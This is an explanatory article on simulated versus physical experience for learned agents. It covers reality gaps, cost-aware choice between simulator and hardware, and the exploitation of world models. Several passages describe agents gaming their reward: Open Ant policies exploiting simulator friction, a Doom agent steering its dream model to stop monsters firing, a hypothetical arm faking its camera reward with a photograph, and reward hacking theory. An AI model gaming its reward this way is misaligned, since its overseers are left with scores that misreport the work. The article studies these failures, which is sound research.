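# Simulated and physical experience in learned agents, and the limits of transfer from simulation to the real world

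## Simulators, learned models and the gap between them and the world

Robots that learn their behavior need a great deal of experience, and most of it comes from simulators, programs that compute the results of an action. Engineers train a controller in simulation, then load it onto a real machine and test whether it still works, a step known as sim-to-real transfer. Other learned agents replace physical experience with video, text or the output of models fitted to recorded data.

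*Reticulating Splines*, a lecture post on the blog argmin.net, traces the practice to the optimal control of the 1960s. In 1962 Arthur Bryson invented a way to improve a control rule by running a model of the system and computing how much each decision had added to the cost. According to the post, the main novelty since then is that engineers no longer write down the equations of motion and assume that the simulator will handle them.

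### A robot that pushes a box

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes a robot arm that has to push a puck across a table to a target. At each step the controller receives the state, 52 numbers that give the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper, and the puck's position, orientation and motion. It returns the action, seven numbers that shift the target angle of each joint. The policy is the rule that turns the state into the action, and it is usually a neural network. After every action the controller receives a reward, which in this task is 0 if the puck is within a set distance of the target and −1 if it is not, so a policy that gets the puck there quickly receives fewer penalties.

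A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm makes many rollouts, adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely, and repeats. The algorithm needs only states, actions and rewards, and its calculations are the same whether these come from a simulator or the physical world.

A simulator can therefore stand in for the table. It computes where the box will be a fraction of a second later from the state, the action, and figures for the box's mass and friction. A world model is a simulator that has learned from data, rather than from hand-written physics, to predict the next state or camera image, usually from the current one and an action. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes world models as promising because real data can shape them directly.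 It also notes that their errors compound over long predictions and that they perform poorly in new environments.

### Why physical trials are scarce

A physical trial is a run on real hardware, and each one takes time, whether or not it succeeds. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured that time on a small home-built arm that moves a cube into a tray and back. In its first unattended session, the arm made 11 attempts in ten minutes. Successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds each. Failed attempts ran up to a limit of about 48 seconds and took up 242 of the 434 seconds (56%) that the arm spent executing a policy. At the end, the arm was hovering a centimeter or two above the cube without grasping it, and its scheduler would have repeated the attempt indefinitely.

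Machines also wear out. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that was built to withstand learning and trained in 80-minute trials. Earlier versions wore holes in their feet. Walking also wore fine dust off the fiberboard floor, which changed the friction under the robot while it was learning. A leg broke during one run and took ten minutes to repair. In a stress test, a motor on the cheaper version overheated and shut down after about half an hour.

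The Open Ant also tangled itself in its own cables, and someone had to stop the run, free the robot and put it back at its starting place, which is called a reset. A simulator resets by overwriting a few numbers, but a person or a second robot skill has to carry the box on the table back. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) treats learning without hand-designed resets as one of the basic requirements for robots that improve on their own.

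Training on a physical robot is also dangerous, because an untrained policy moves more or less at random, and a random movement by an industrial arm can break the arm or hurt someone. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which a physical robot pushes a box to a target, gives expense and danger as the reasons for training in simulation. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) gives much the same reasons for reinforcement learning in general.

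The largest difference between simulated and physical experience may be scale. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each on the equivalent of about 13 hours of robot time. One physical robot would have had to walk continuously for more than three years to gather the same amount of experience. Current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, while no laboratory has thousands of identical robot arms and thousands of people to reset the objects they move.

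Learning on hardware is still possible. The Open Ant learned a slow but competent walk from physical experience alone in about an hour. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes a system that learned assembly and cable routing on real arms in 25 to 50 minutes. It also describes a four-legged robot that learned to stand and walk within an hour by fitting a world model to its own experience and practicing inside that model. These results depend on automated rewards, reliable equipment and some solution to the reset problem, and each run taught a fairly narrow skill. Physical experience remains hard enough to collect that engineers ration it.

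### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that people often confuse. One is the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and the real environment in dynamics, sensing or actuation. One can picture the gap in dynamics as the distance between the next states that the two environments produce from the same state and action, averaged over the situations that occur in the real world.

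The performance gap concerns one particular policy. It is the difference between that policy's score in simulation and its score in reality:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here π is the policy and J is its expected return, the average over many rollouts of the sum of rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. J_sim(π) is the expected return in the simulator, and J_real(π) is the expected return on the real robot. The bars denote the absolute value, so the gap is never negative. Engineers often use the success rate instead of J.

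The absolute value of the gap matters because simulators can overestimate or underestimate real success rates. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies on a cheap desktop arm and in a careful digital copy of it, and the simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. In *DREAM* (2026), which used a simulated reconstruction of the robot's actual workspace, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. In both studies, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, but the samples were small, with five policies in the first and three in the second.

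Lupu and colleagues took ten of their simulated policies for the Open Ant, spread evenly from mediocre to best, and ran them on the robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best in simulation came sixth. Simulation error can lead to the wrong choice of policy when it varies from policy to policy, whereas an equal error for every policy would leave the ranking unchanged.

### How the two gaps come apart

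Suppose that one policy gives the box a single shove and lets it slide, while another keeps the gripper against the box and uses a camera to correct its push along the way. A box that leaves the gripper at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration of gravity. At one meter per second, it slides 17 centimeters if μ is 0.30 and a little over 20 if μ is 0.25. If the box must stop within two centimeters of the mark, that error in the simulated friction is enough to make a shove that always succeeds in simulation always fail on the real table. The policy that stays in contact with the box would still push it to the mark if the real friction were double the simulated value, provided that the motors were strong enough. The reality gap is the same for both policies, because they use the same simulator and the same table.

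In *Push Smarter, Not Harder* (2025), a small wheeled robot had to push ten boxes into a receptacle, and friction between the boxes and the walls mattered more than it had in simulation. One policy often gathered up to seven boxes in a corner and pushed them all along the wall, and it delivered 3.2 boxes on average. The other pushed one or two at a time and delivered 8.0. Some of that difference is probably due to skill, but the wall friction hurt the first policy far more. *A Single Diffusion-Policy Controller for Multi-Task Block Pushing with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2026) reports a policy that tolerated differences in friction. It went from simulation to a real robot with no further training and solved all 36 test tasks. Some of the tasks were on high-friction floor mats and others on slippery parchment paper, so no single friction value in a simulator could have been right for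 both.

Control theory provides an example of the reverse case, a small reality gap with a large performance gap. *When are two systems similar?*, a page of JuliaControl's software documentation, compares three simple models. The first, in engineers' notation for linear systems, is P₁ = 100/(s + 1). When its input rises by one unit, its output climbs smoothly to 100. P₂ is the same system with two extra lags of 25 milliseconds each, so brief that the two systems would be hard to tell apart from noisy measurements. But when each output is fed back to correct the input, as happens with any policy that watches the box, P₁ settles while P₂ becomes unstable. Without feedback, P₃ = 100/(s − 1) behaves nothing like P₁, because its output grows without limit. With the same feedback, P₁ becomes 100/(s + 101) and P₃ becomes 100/(s + 99), which behave almost identically. Cutting the feedback to a fifth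 of its strength makes P₂ stable as well, so a gentler controller would have worked despite the modeling error.

A general bound shows how far small errors can reach. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) restates the simulation lemma, a result of Kearns and Singh from 2002. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then for any policy

| J_model(π) − J_world(π) | ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × ε

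where γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which each further step discounts a reward. The one-step error ε is the largest disagreement between model and world about the probability of any next event, averaged over the states and actions that the policy meets in the model. Errors in places where the policy never goes therefore cost nothing. Errors along its path can cost a lot. With γ at 0.99 the multiplier is 19,800, while the highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing at all unless ε is below about half a percent. This is a worst case, and policies that correct themselves usually do much better.

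*Reticulating Splines* concludes that a model must be "perfect in exactly the right places", and adds that engineers can seldom know those places in advance. More detail does not always help. The post cites work on autonomous driving in which a crude model of the car's motion worked as well as a more accurate one. Aljalbout and colleagues point to similar findings for learned models, where accuracy near high-scoring behavior mattered more than uniform accuracy.

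### Where the reality gap comes from

Contact is probably the largest source of simulation error for a robot that pushes things. Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and model contact at idealized points, but real cardboard gives way and its edges round off. In *PGDG* (2026), a study of robots handling objects with two arms, this softness lowered the effective friction and tilted the contact forces. As a result, the object slipped unexpectedly in the middle of a movement that had worked in simulation.

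Friction is difficult to simulate even between hard objects, because someone has to give the simulator a friction coefficient. In *Objectives as Policies* (2026), a vision-language model, which is a network trained on images and text, estimated the coefficients. The robot's planner then predicted a stable grasp on a 3D-printed cup, but the real cup slid out of the same grasp. A single correct coefficient may not exist. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) analyzed 2,000 identical robot pushes of a block on each of four surfaces. The block's path varied widely, mostly because friction depended on the direction of sliding. On two of the plastics, friction also drifted as the surface wore. Simulators commonly assume that friction is the same everywhere and in every direction.

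Simulated motors tend to respond instantly, whereas real motors lag and their gears have slack. Lupu and colleagues found that their cheaper motor acted one control step late. An arm with such a delay keeps pushing after the policy sends the stop command, so the box overshoots. At high speed, the delay can also make the movement jerky or unstable.

Few simulators model how a mobile robot's battery voltage drops under load and with age. Since motor torque depends on voltage, a robot that pushes a heavy box easily in simulation may stall against the same box when its battery is low.

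Simulators usually include sensor noise but model it too simply, as independent random errors of constant size. A real depth camera is less accurate at long range and loses whole patches of data at the edges of objects. A policy trained on the simple noise can misjudge where the edge of the box is and push past it. Simulators mostly leave out communication delays and failures. Messages between a real robot and its computer can arrive late or not at all, which makes the arm freeze or jerk into a safety routine that was not part of the policy's training. Brief communication dropouts interrupted long learning runs on the Open Ant.

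Measurements alone cannot always show which part of a simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that a block that resists a push may be heavy, rough, or both. A simulator with the wrong mass and a compensating error in friction could reproduce every recorded push and still mispredict what happens when the robot tries to lift the block.

One way to address the gap is to make the simulator more accurate, either by measuring the real system better or by training a residual model to correct the remaining error. The other is to make the policy tolerant of the simulator's errors, most often by domain randomization, which means training the policy across many simulators with varied physics and appearance.

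### What it means for an agent to prefer simulation

The claim that a learning system prefers simulated experience can mean three different things. Often it describes a choice about where to get data. The designers, or a sampling rule they wrote, choose between a physical push and a simulated one based on which takes fewer resources, and the policy plays no part in the choice.

It can also describe what an optimizer does with simulated scores. An algorithm that ranks policies by their return in the simulator keeps the highest-ranked ones, even if they score well only because the simulator is wrong. This is known as model exploitation. In early experiments with the Open Ant, some policies earned high rewards by jittering the robot's feet very fast, which slid it forward in simulation but not on the real floor. The optimizer could not have penalized this behavior because it had no access to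 the real floor.

The remaining sense concerns an agent's own actions while it is running. If the box-pushing arm computes its reward from a camera image, it might score as well by holding a photograph of a correctly placed box in front of the lens as by moving the box. An agent that learned to do this would literally be seeking artificial input.

None of these senses implies a wish or a feeling, because a cost comparison, a ranking by simulated return or a reward computed from pixels can produce the pattern on its own.

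## A pole-balancing controller that chooses between simulation and hardware

An algorithm has good reason to simulate when a simulation yields more information for the effort it takes than a physical trial does. *Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that uses this comparison to tune the controller of a cart-pole, a motorized cart carrying a hinged pole that falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. Before each experiment, the algorithm chooses which settings to try and whether to try them in a simulator or on the machine.

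The controller is much simpler than a neural network. It sets the motor voltage to a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A standard design method computes the four weights from two settings, so the algorithm only has to search over those two. Each trial lasts 30 seconds and produces a score J, where lower is better. J is a weighted average of the squares of the voltage and the same four quantities.

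### Bayesian optimization and entropy search

Bayesian optimization finds good settings when only a few tests are practical. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts how well each possible setting will perform and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The model assumes that similar settings perform similarly, so a test reduces uncertainty mainly near the tested setting. After each test, the algorithm updates the model and uses it to choose the next setting to test.

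According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), Bayesian optimization may need only tens of tests to tune a controller, whereas reinforcement learning with neural networks typically needs millions of interactions. But the controller has to be simple. The vast majority of the hardware studies in the review tuned fewer than ten settings.

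A simple version of the method tests the setting with the lowest plausible cost, which is the predicted cost minus some multiple of its uncertainty. Marco and colleagues built on a different version, entropy search, which runs the test that should reveal most about where the best setting lies. From the model, it computes the probability p that each setting is the best one. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the search still is:

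H = −Σ p log₂ p

If four settings are equally likely to be the best, the entropy is 2 bits. A test that rules out two of them lowers it to 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit of information. Since the result of a test isn't known in advance, the algorithm averages the gain over the results that are possible under the model. The most informative test is often on a setting other than the one that currently looks best.

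### Why simulation cannot remove all the uncertainty

Marco and colleagues model the cost on the real machine as the simulated cost plus an unknown error:

J(θ) = J_sim(θ) + J_err(θ)

Here θ stands for the two settings, and the error can differ from one θ to another. The model treats the two terms as independent, so their variances add up:

Var J(θ) = Var J_sim(θ) + Var J_err(θ)

Running the simulator measures J_sim, and enough runs reduce the first variance almost to zero. The second variance does not change, because the simulator returns the same number whether it is accurate at those settings or badly wrong. A physical trial directly measures the sum of J_sim and the simulator's error. The model assumes that this error changes smoothly across settings, so one trial also gives some information about the error at neighboring settings.

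In the cart-pole experiment, Marco and colleagues gave the error term an initial variance of 0.000384, 24 times the 0.000016 they gave the simulated cost. Knowing the simulated cost at some setting exactly would therefore have reduced the standard deviation of the real cost there only from 0.0200 to 0.0196.

### Information per unit of cost

An algorithm that simply maximized information would always choose the machine, which measures the real cost directly. The rule therefore divides the expected gain by what the experiment costs:

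choose the θ and the source i that maximize E[ΔH_i(θ)] / t_i

The source i is either the simulator or the machine, ΔH is the reduction in entropy, and t is the effort one experiment takes, measured for instance in seconds.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a simulation takes 1 unit of effort and should yield 0.1 units of information, while a physical trial takes 60 and should yield 2. The expected yield per unit of effort is 0.1 for the simulation and about 0.033 for the trial, so the algorithm simulates, even though the trial should yield 20 times as much information. Each simulation leaves less to discover. Once the next one should yield only 0.02 units, the algorithm runs a physical trial instead. That trial may change the model enough to make simulation worthwhile again, so the algorithm can switch back and forth.

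### The cart-pole experiment

The simulator was a model from the cart-pole's manufacturer. It computed a 30-second run in about one second, so Marco and colleagues set the effort of a simulated run at 1 and that of a hardware run at 30. Runs that exceeded the safety limits received a fixed penalty of 0.06 on the machine or 0.04 in simulation. A mediocre backup controller kept the pole upright between trials, so nobody had to reset the machine.

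In one run the paper describes in detail, the algorithm began with nine simulations, which mapped the regions of unstable controllers without risking the machine. It used the machine for its 10th experiment, returned to the simulator for three more, used the machine again for the 14th and then stopped. The controller it chose had a cost of 0.0194 on the real machine.

Marco and colleagues ran their method ten times and compared it with ten runs of entropy search on hardware alone. Their method used an average of 2.7 physical trials and 11.9 simulations, while the hardware-only search used 3.5 physical trials. At 30 seconds per trial and one second per simulation, their method took about 93 seconds and the hardware-only search took 105. Its final controllers were 33% better on average. Their method found a stable controller in every run, while the hardware-only search failed to find one in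 four of its ten runs.

Those four failures probably account for much of the 33%, since each was counted in the average as 0.06, about three times the cost of a good controller. So the main benefit of simulation was reliability, though ten runs per method is a small sample. The trial counts also leave out some initial experiments that Marco and colleagues used to choose the model's variances and other constants.

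### Moving up and down a chain of simulators

Three years earlier, Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, had automated a similar choice for reinforcement learning. Their method arranges several simulators in a chain, with the crudest and easiest to run at the bottom and the real world at the top. The learner starts at the bottom and moves up a level once it has identified the best action there. It carries up an upper limit on each action's value, so it doesn't test actions that the level below has shown to be poor.

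The learner can also return from hardware to simulation. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a remote-controlled car whose best path in simulation has tight turns. The real car spins out on them. The learner then copies that result into the simulator's records and searches there for the best remaining path, so it needs fewer runs with the real car.

In a small example with five actions, the learner needs 20 samples of an action to be sure of its average reward, so learning at the top level alone takes 100 samples. Four actions tie for best in the crudest simulator, so only those four need testing in the middle simulator. Two of them still tie there, so the top level needs only 40 samples.

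Cutler and colleagues then changed the top level so that both of these favorites did badly. A learner that could only move up used 60 samples in the middle simulator and 80 at the top. A learner that could also move back down used 80 in the middle and 60 at the top, the same total but with 20 samples shifted to a level that takes fewer resources. On the physical car, the full method found near-optimal driving policies with fewer real samples than one-way transfer or learning without simulators.

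The method assumes that the simulators are optimistic, meaning that none of them undervalues an action by more than a known margin. This was plausible for the car, because its crudest simulator assumed that every maneuver would succeed. It does not hold everywhere. The simulated workspace in *DREAM*, for example, mostly underestimated real success rates. If an action is really worth 0.9, but the simulator rates it at 0.5 and the assumed margin is 0.1, the learner concludes that the action is worth at most 0.6. It then chooses another action worth 0.8 and never tries the better one in the real world.

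Sifaou and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization*, used information per unit of cost to choose between simulators in reinforcement learning. Their algorithm trains three policies on different random halves of a set of recorded data, then picks the simulator expected to give the most information per unit of cost about which policy is best. They tested it on a simulated two-legged runner, with lower-cost simulators that multiplied gravity by 1.25, 2 and 2.75. It did better than always using the lowest-cost or the most accurate simulator. Splitting the budget evenly across all the simulators worked almost as well as the algorithm when the budget was large, but much worse when it was small.

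### Successors on a robot drive and a test car

In the cart-pole experiment, the assumed size of the simulator's error stayed fixed. Nobar, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Data-driven Controller Tuning with Digital Twins*, re-estimate this error after every physical trial. When the estimate grows, their algorithm gives simulated results less weight and raises the penalty for running each simulation, which ranges from a tenth of the penalty for a physical trial to the full amount. The penalty therefore reflects the simulator's unreliability as well as its computing time.

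One test used the motor drive of a robot joint, where the method had two settings to tune. Over 20 repetitions, it needed five physical trials on average. A multi-fidelity method without these corrections needed seven, and a hardware-only search needed nine. In a separate numerical test, the motor's friction doubled partway through while the simulator stayed the same. The method found the new best settings in 10 trials on the altered system, while the search that did not use the simulator needed more than 18.

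Carmakers usually finish simulating before they start road tests. Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025) kept that order in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, when they tuned six steering settings for a self-driving Volkswagen Golf. Their algorithm ran 80 simulations and then 17 laps with the real car, and it could not return to the simulator between laps. On the real car, the best settings from simulation scored 0.282 (lower is better), compared with 0.351 for an engineer's manual tuning and 0.258 for the best settings overall.

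The car achieved that 0.258 on its first lap. The algorithm had chosen the settings for that lap using only simulated data, but it weighed possible improvement under uncertainty instead of taking the best simulated result. None of the other 16 laps improved on that result, and the car failed to complete five of them.

### When the assumed error is too small

The rule computes information gains from its own model, so its choices depend on what that model assumes about the simulator's error. If someone sets the variance of J_err close to zero, the rule treats each simulation as a nearly perfect measurement of the real cost, at a thirtieth of the effort, and almost never selects a physical trial. The search then settles with high confidence on whatever scores best in the simulator, and policies come to exploit a model's errors in the same way.

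Marco and colleagues' stopping rule offers some protection. The search continues until the standard deviation at the best setting falls below half that of the error term. Simulations alone can never bring it that low, so at least one physical trial is required. But if the assumed error is far too small, a single trial may be enough to end the search.

Nobar and colleagues saw the problem in a numerical study, where they corrupted a simulator until its cost estimates were off by more than 20% on average and by over 100% in places. A search without simulation needed an average of 22 evaluations of the accurate system to find the best settings. A standard multi-fidelity method kept sampling the bad simulator and had still not found them after the same number of evaluations. Their own method needed six evaluations when it started with 10 simulations, but 10 evaluations when it started with 20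 or 30 simulations, so extra simulated data could harm even that method.

One remedy is to estimate the error from data, but the method is meant to use few physical trials, so little data is available. Stenger and colleagues warn that the usual way of fitting such a model's constants can give poor results when observations are scarce, and they recommend building in prior expectations about the constants. Nobar and colleagues estimate the error by comparing how fast and how smoothly the motor moves to a new position, so their estimate can also miss slack in the gears that does not affect those measures.

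A policy search can also rely too heavily on a simulator to decide where to look. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (Mendez, Schena and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a numerical model of wind-farm control, using a more accurate model in place of the physical system. Although the simulator's predictions were substantially biased, a search that started near its best policy was ahead of unguided searches from the first evaluations. The unguided searches eventually overtook it when it had to stay too close to that policy, but it kept its lead when good measured results could widen the search region.

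### When one bad result ends the search

A learner can also go wrong by avoiding whatever once gave a bad result. In 2001, the organizational scholars Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose a risky option gives a reward of +5 or −3 with equal probability, and a safe option always gives 0. The risky option's average reward is +1, so a learner should prefer it. A greedy learner tries the risky option once and then always picks the option with the better average so far. If the first result is −3, the learner picks the safe option from then on. The safe option provides no information about the risky one, so the estimate of −3 never changes.

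Half of all such learners give up on the risky option after the first try. Others start with +5 but later hit a run of losses that pulls their average below zero, and about 72% of all the learners permanently settle on the safe option in the long run. The errors are lopsided because a learner that overestimates the risky option keeps choosing it and so corrects the estimate, while one that underestimates it stops collecting the evidence that could correct it.

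One remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty to the learner's estimate. The standard deviation of a single risky payoff is 4. Adding that to the estimate of −3 gives the risky option a score of +1, so the learner tries it again. A second payoff of −3 would shrink the bonus to about 2.8, and the learner would then give up on the risky option unless the bonus grows again while the option goes untried.

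Physical trials can trigger the same effect. Suppose an early trial ends in a crash, and the algorithm counts the repair time as part of the normal cost of a trial. In the invented example above, raising that cost from 60 to 600 would cut the trial's yield from 0.033 per unit of cost to 0.0033. The algorithm would then choose the simulation, which yields 0.02. It would return to the machine only when simulations yielded almost nothing, and until then it could not discover that the crash was a fluke.

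Penalties for failed runs can have a similar effect within the search. Zhao and colleagues gave each failed lap a cost of 1, about four times that of a good lap. Because the model predicts similar costs for similar settings, one failure raises the predicted cost of neighboring settings. This is useful if the settings caused the failure, but if a gust of wind did, the search may avoid good settings nearby.

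Some caution is still sensible, because failures on hardware can damage the machine. *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske, 2020) allows only tests for which the model's uncertainty is below a set limit, which keeps each new policy close to ones already tried. Each test reduces the uncertainty around it, so the permitted region grows during the search. In a two-dimensional example, the search first found a mediocre solution, then moved outward in small steps until it reached the best one.

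## Game-playing agents trained inside a learned copy of the game

The cart-pole algorithm could stop simulating at any time and try a controller on the machine. An agent that trains entirely inside a learned model is not tested this way until training ends, so an error in the model that raises its score can shape the policy throughout training. Most research on this problem uses video games, because researchers can run thousands of games to see what a policy learned. "Reality" here means the original game program, and the test is whether a policy trained in a learned copy can play the original.

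### Monsters that never fire

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a scene from the shooting game Doom. Monsters shoot the fireballs from the far side of a room, and the agent earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the agent survives an average of 750 steps over 100 rounds.

The agent has three parts. V, for vision, compresses each image into 64 numbers. M, for memory, is a recurrent network that carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. It uses that summary, the 64 numbers and the agent's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. C, the controller, is a linear formula with 1,088 weights that turns V's numbers and M's summary into an action. V and M together form the world model, which has about six million weights and so contains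 nearly all of the agent's complexity.

V and M first learned from recordings of 10,000 rounds played by an agent that moved at random. M could then replace the game, because each of its predictions could serve as the input for the next one. Ha and Schmidhuber call this simulated game a dream. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of C in the dream and kept the ones that survived longest.

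In early experiments, the algorithm found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the dream from firing at all in some rounds. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move so that it vanished. Neither trick works in Doom itself. C received M's internal summary, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory, so it could find movements that pushed M into a state from which no fireballs followed. The training data probably made this easier, because random play survives for only about 210 steps on average and so provided few examples of how the game responds to skilled dodging.

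Ha and Schmidhuber made the trick harder by adding randomness. M assigns probabilities to several kinds of next moment, and a random draw picks one. A setting called temperature, τ, changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If M assigns a 10% chance to a monster firing, a temperature of 1 leaves that chance unchanged. At 0.5 it falls to 1.2%, and at 0.1 to about three in ten billion. At 1.3 it rises to nearly 16%. Higher temperatures also make the fireballs' paths less predictable.

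They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the game, with these average survival times in steps:

| Temperature | In the dream | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

For comparison, random play scored 210 in the game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820.

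At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the dream never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller got a perfect score, so the scores didn't measure how well it dodged, and the resulting policy did no better than random movement. The agent did not need a trick to score well here, as it did when it made the fireballs vanish.

Added randomness made the monsters fire, which gave the controller something to learn. It also disrupted tricks that depended on steering M through a precise series of internal states, but a policy of avoiding fireballs still worked. At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and the policy scored higher in the game than in training. At 1.30, the dream was so hard that the controller learned less, although its results varied less from round to round.

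Ha and Schmidhuber had to test policies in the actual game to find the best temperature, because the dream scores are highest at 0.10, where the policy fails in the game. Randomness makes the model's errors harder to exploit but does not remove them. For more difficult games, they proposed a loop in which the trained agent plays the game, M learns from the new recordings, and C trains again.

### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

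Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score leads to overestimates even when no policy has found a trick. Suppose 100 policies all have a true value of 10, and the model's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the largest of 100 normally distributed errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The best-looking policy therefore appears to be worth

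10 + 2.5 × 2 = 15

but earns 10 in the world. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, though slowly. The best of three would appear to be worth 11.7, the best of 30 about 14, and the best of 1,000 about 16.5.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where an analyst picks the project with the highest estimated value. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general inequality:

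E[max X] ≥ max E[X]

The highest of several estimates is, on average, at least as high as the highest of their individual averages. A reinforcement learner that takes the highest estimate across actions at every step can therefore build up overestimates in its predictions of future reward.

As with the cart-pole, more simulation would not remove the model's error, so the chosen policy would still appear to be worth 15. New trials in the world would average 10, because they were not used to choose the policy.

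The choice does no harm in the example because all the policies are equally good, but it can do harm when the model is more wrong about some policies than others. Suppose the model correctly values a familiar policy at 12. Another 100 unfamiliar policies are worth 8 each, and the model's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of those estimates will be about 13, so the optimizer will pick that policy and score 4 points less than it would have with the familiar one.

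Learned models tend to have uneven errors of this kind. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) traces such errors to situations that the training data barely covered, where a model can produce images that look plausible but no longer follow the real dynamics. An optimizer that searches widely will reach those situations.

Ordinary accuracy checks can miss the problem because they test a model on data like its training data, while an optimized policy may lead to situations unlike that data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example from refugee matching. Leading methods estimated large, stable gains from new matching policies, and the models had passed cross-validation and calibration checks, but none of the gains were real.

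One correction is to discount high estimates according to how unreliable they are. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the Bayesian version of this correction. If true values vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 2, then only a fifth of an estimate's difference from 10 is likely to be real, so an estimate of 15 should come down to 11. This works only if someone knows how large the model's errors are, and the cart-pole's error term had the same problem.

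### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

Because an equal error for every policy leaves their order unchanged, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation by ranking. A model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) and J_world(π) < J_world(π′)

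An optimizer that relies on the model would replace π′ with π and do worse in the world. An inaccurate model can avoid this error. In one of their examples, a model of a three-state world mixes 30% pure chance into its dynamics. It gets the returns wrong but ranks the policies correctly.

Their main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy along with every policy reached by slightly changing its action probabilities. The set of all policies meets this condition. In such a set, a reversed pair exists unless the model and the world rank every policy identically, or one of them gives all policies the same return.

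The proof treats return as height on a landscape where each point is a policy. The model and the world have separate landscapes, each with a steepest uphill direction at every point. If those directions differ at all, some small step goes uphill in the model and downhill in the world, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings are the same.

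The theorem still holds when the search is limited to policies that come within any fixed margin of the best possible return, or to policies that choose nearly the same action every time. The same argument also proves an earlier theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues about reward hacking, in which the dynamics are right but the reward is wrong.

Choosing from a short list of policies can help. The model will rank the policies correctly if its error in estimating each policy's return is less than half the smallest difference between any two real returns. But checking this requires measuring the real returns, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

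Skalse and colleagues found a more general guarantee for rewards. For almost any finite list of policies, there is a different reward that turns some preferences between them into ties but reverses none. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that world models have no equivalent guarantee. Their counterexample has two states, each with one rewarded action, and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so only in the first state. The dynamics cannot change the order of these policies, so every possible model ranks them identically. The list is therefore safe, but no model can turn any of its preferences into ties. Whether another list is safe depends on its details, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues know of no simple test that works for every list.

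They then relax the definition to ignore small reversals. A model counts as ε-exploitable only if the model prefers π by more than ε while the world prefers π′ by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter, is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

Here δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any next event, over all states and actions. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

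With an error δ of 1% and a tolerance ε of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Doubling the horizon requires reducing the error to about a quarter of its value. A horizon of 100 steps, which corresponds to the common choice of γ = 0.99, would require an error of about 0.01%. This is a demanding standard, particularly since δ is the model's worst error in any situation, including those no sensible policy would reach.

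The main theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but it does not show how much return a trained policy would lose in practice or whether training would ever find the pair. In two of the examples that Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed, the highest possible return was 10. A model with an error of 0.64 produced a reversal of 4.35, but one with an error of 0.81 produced a reversal of only 0.66. The safe-horizon formula could rule out only reversals above about 8.5 in the first case and 8.8 in the second.

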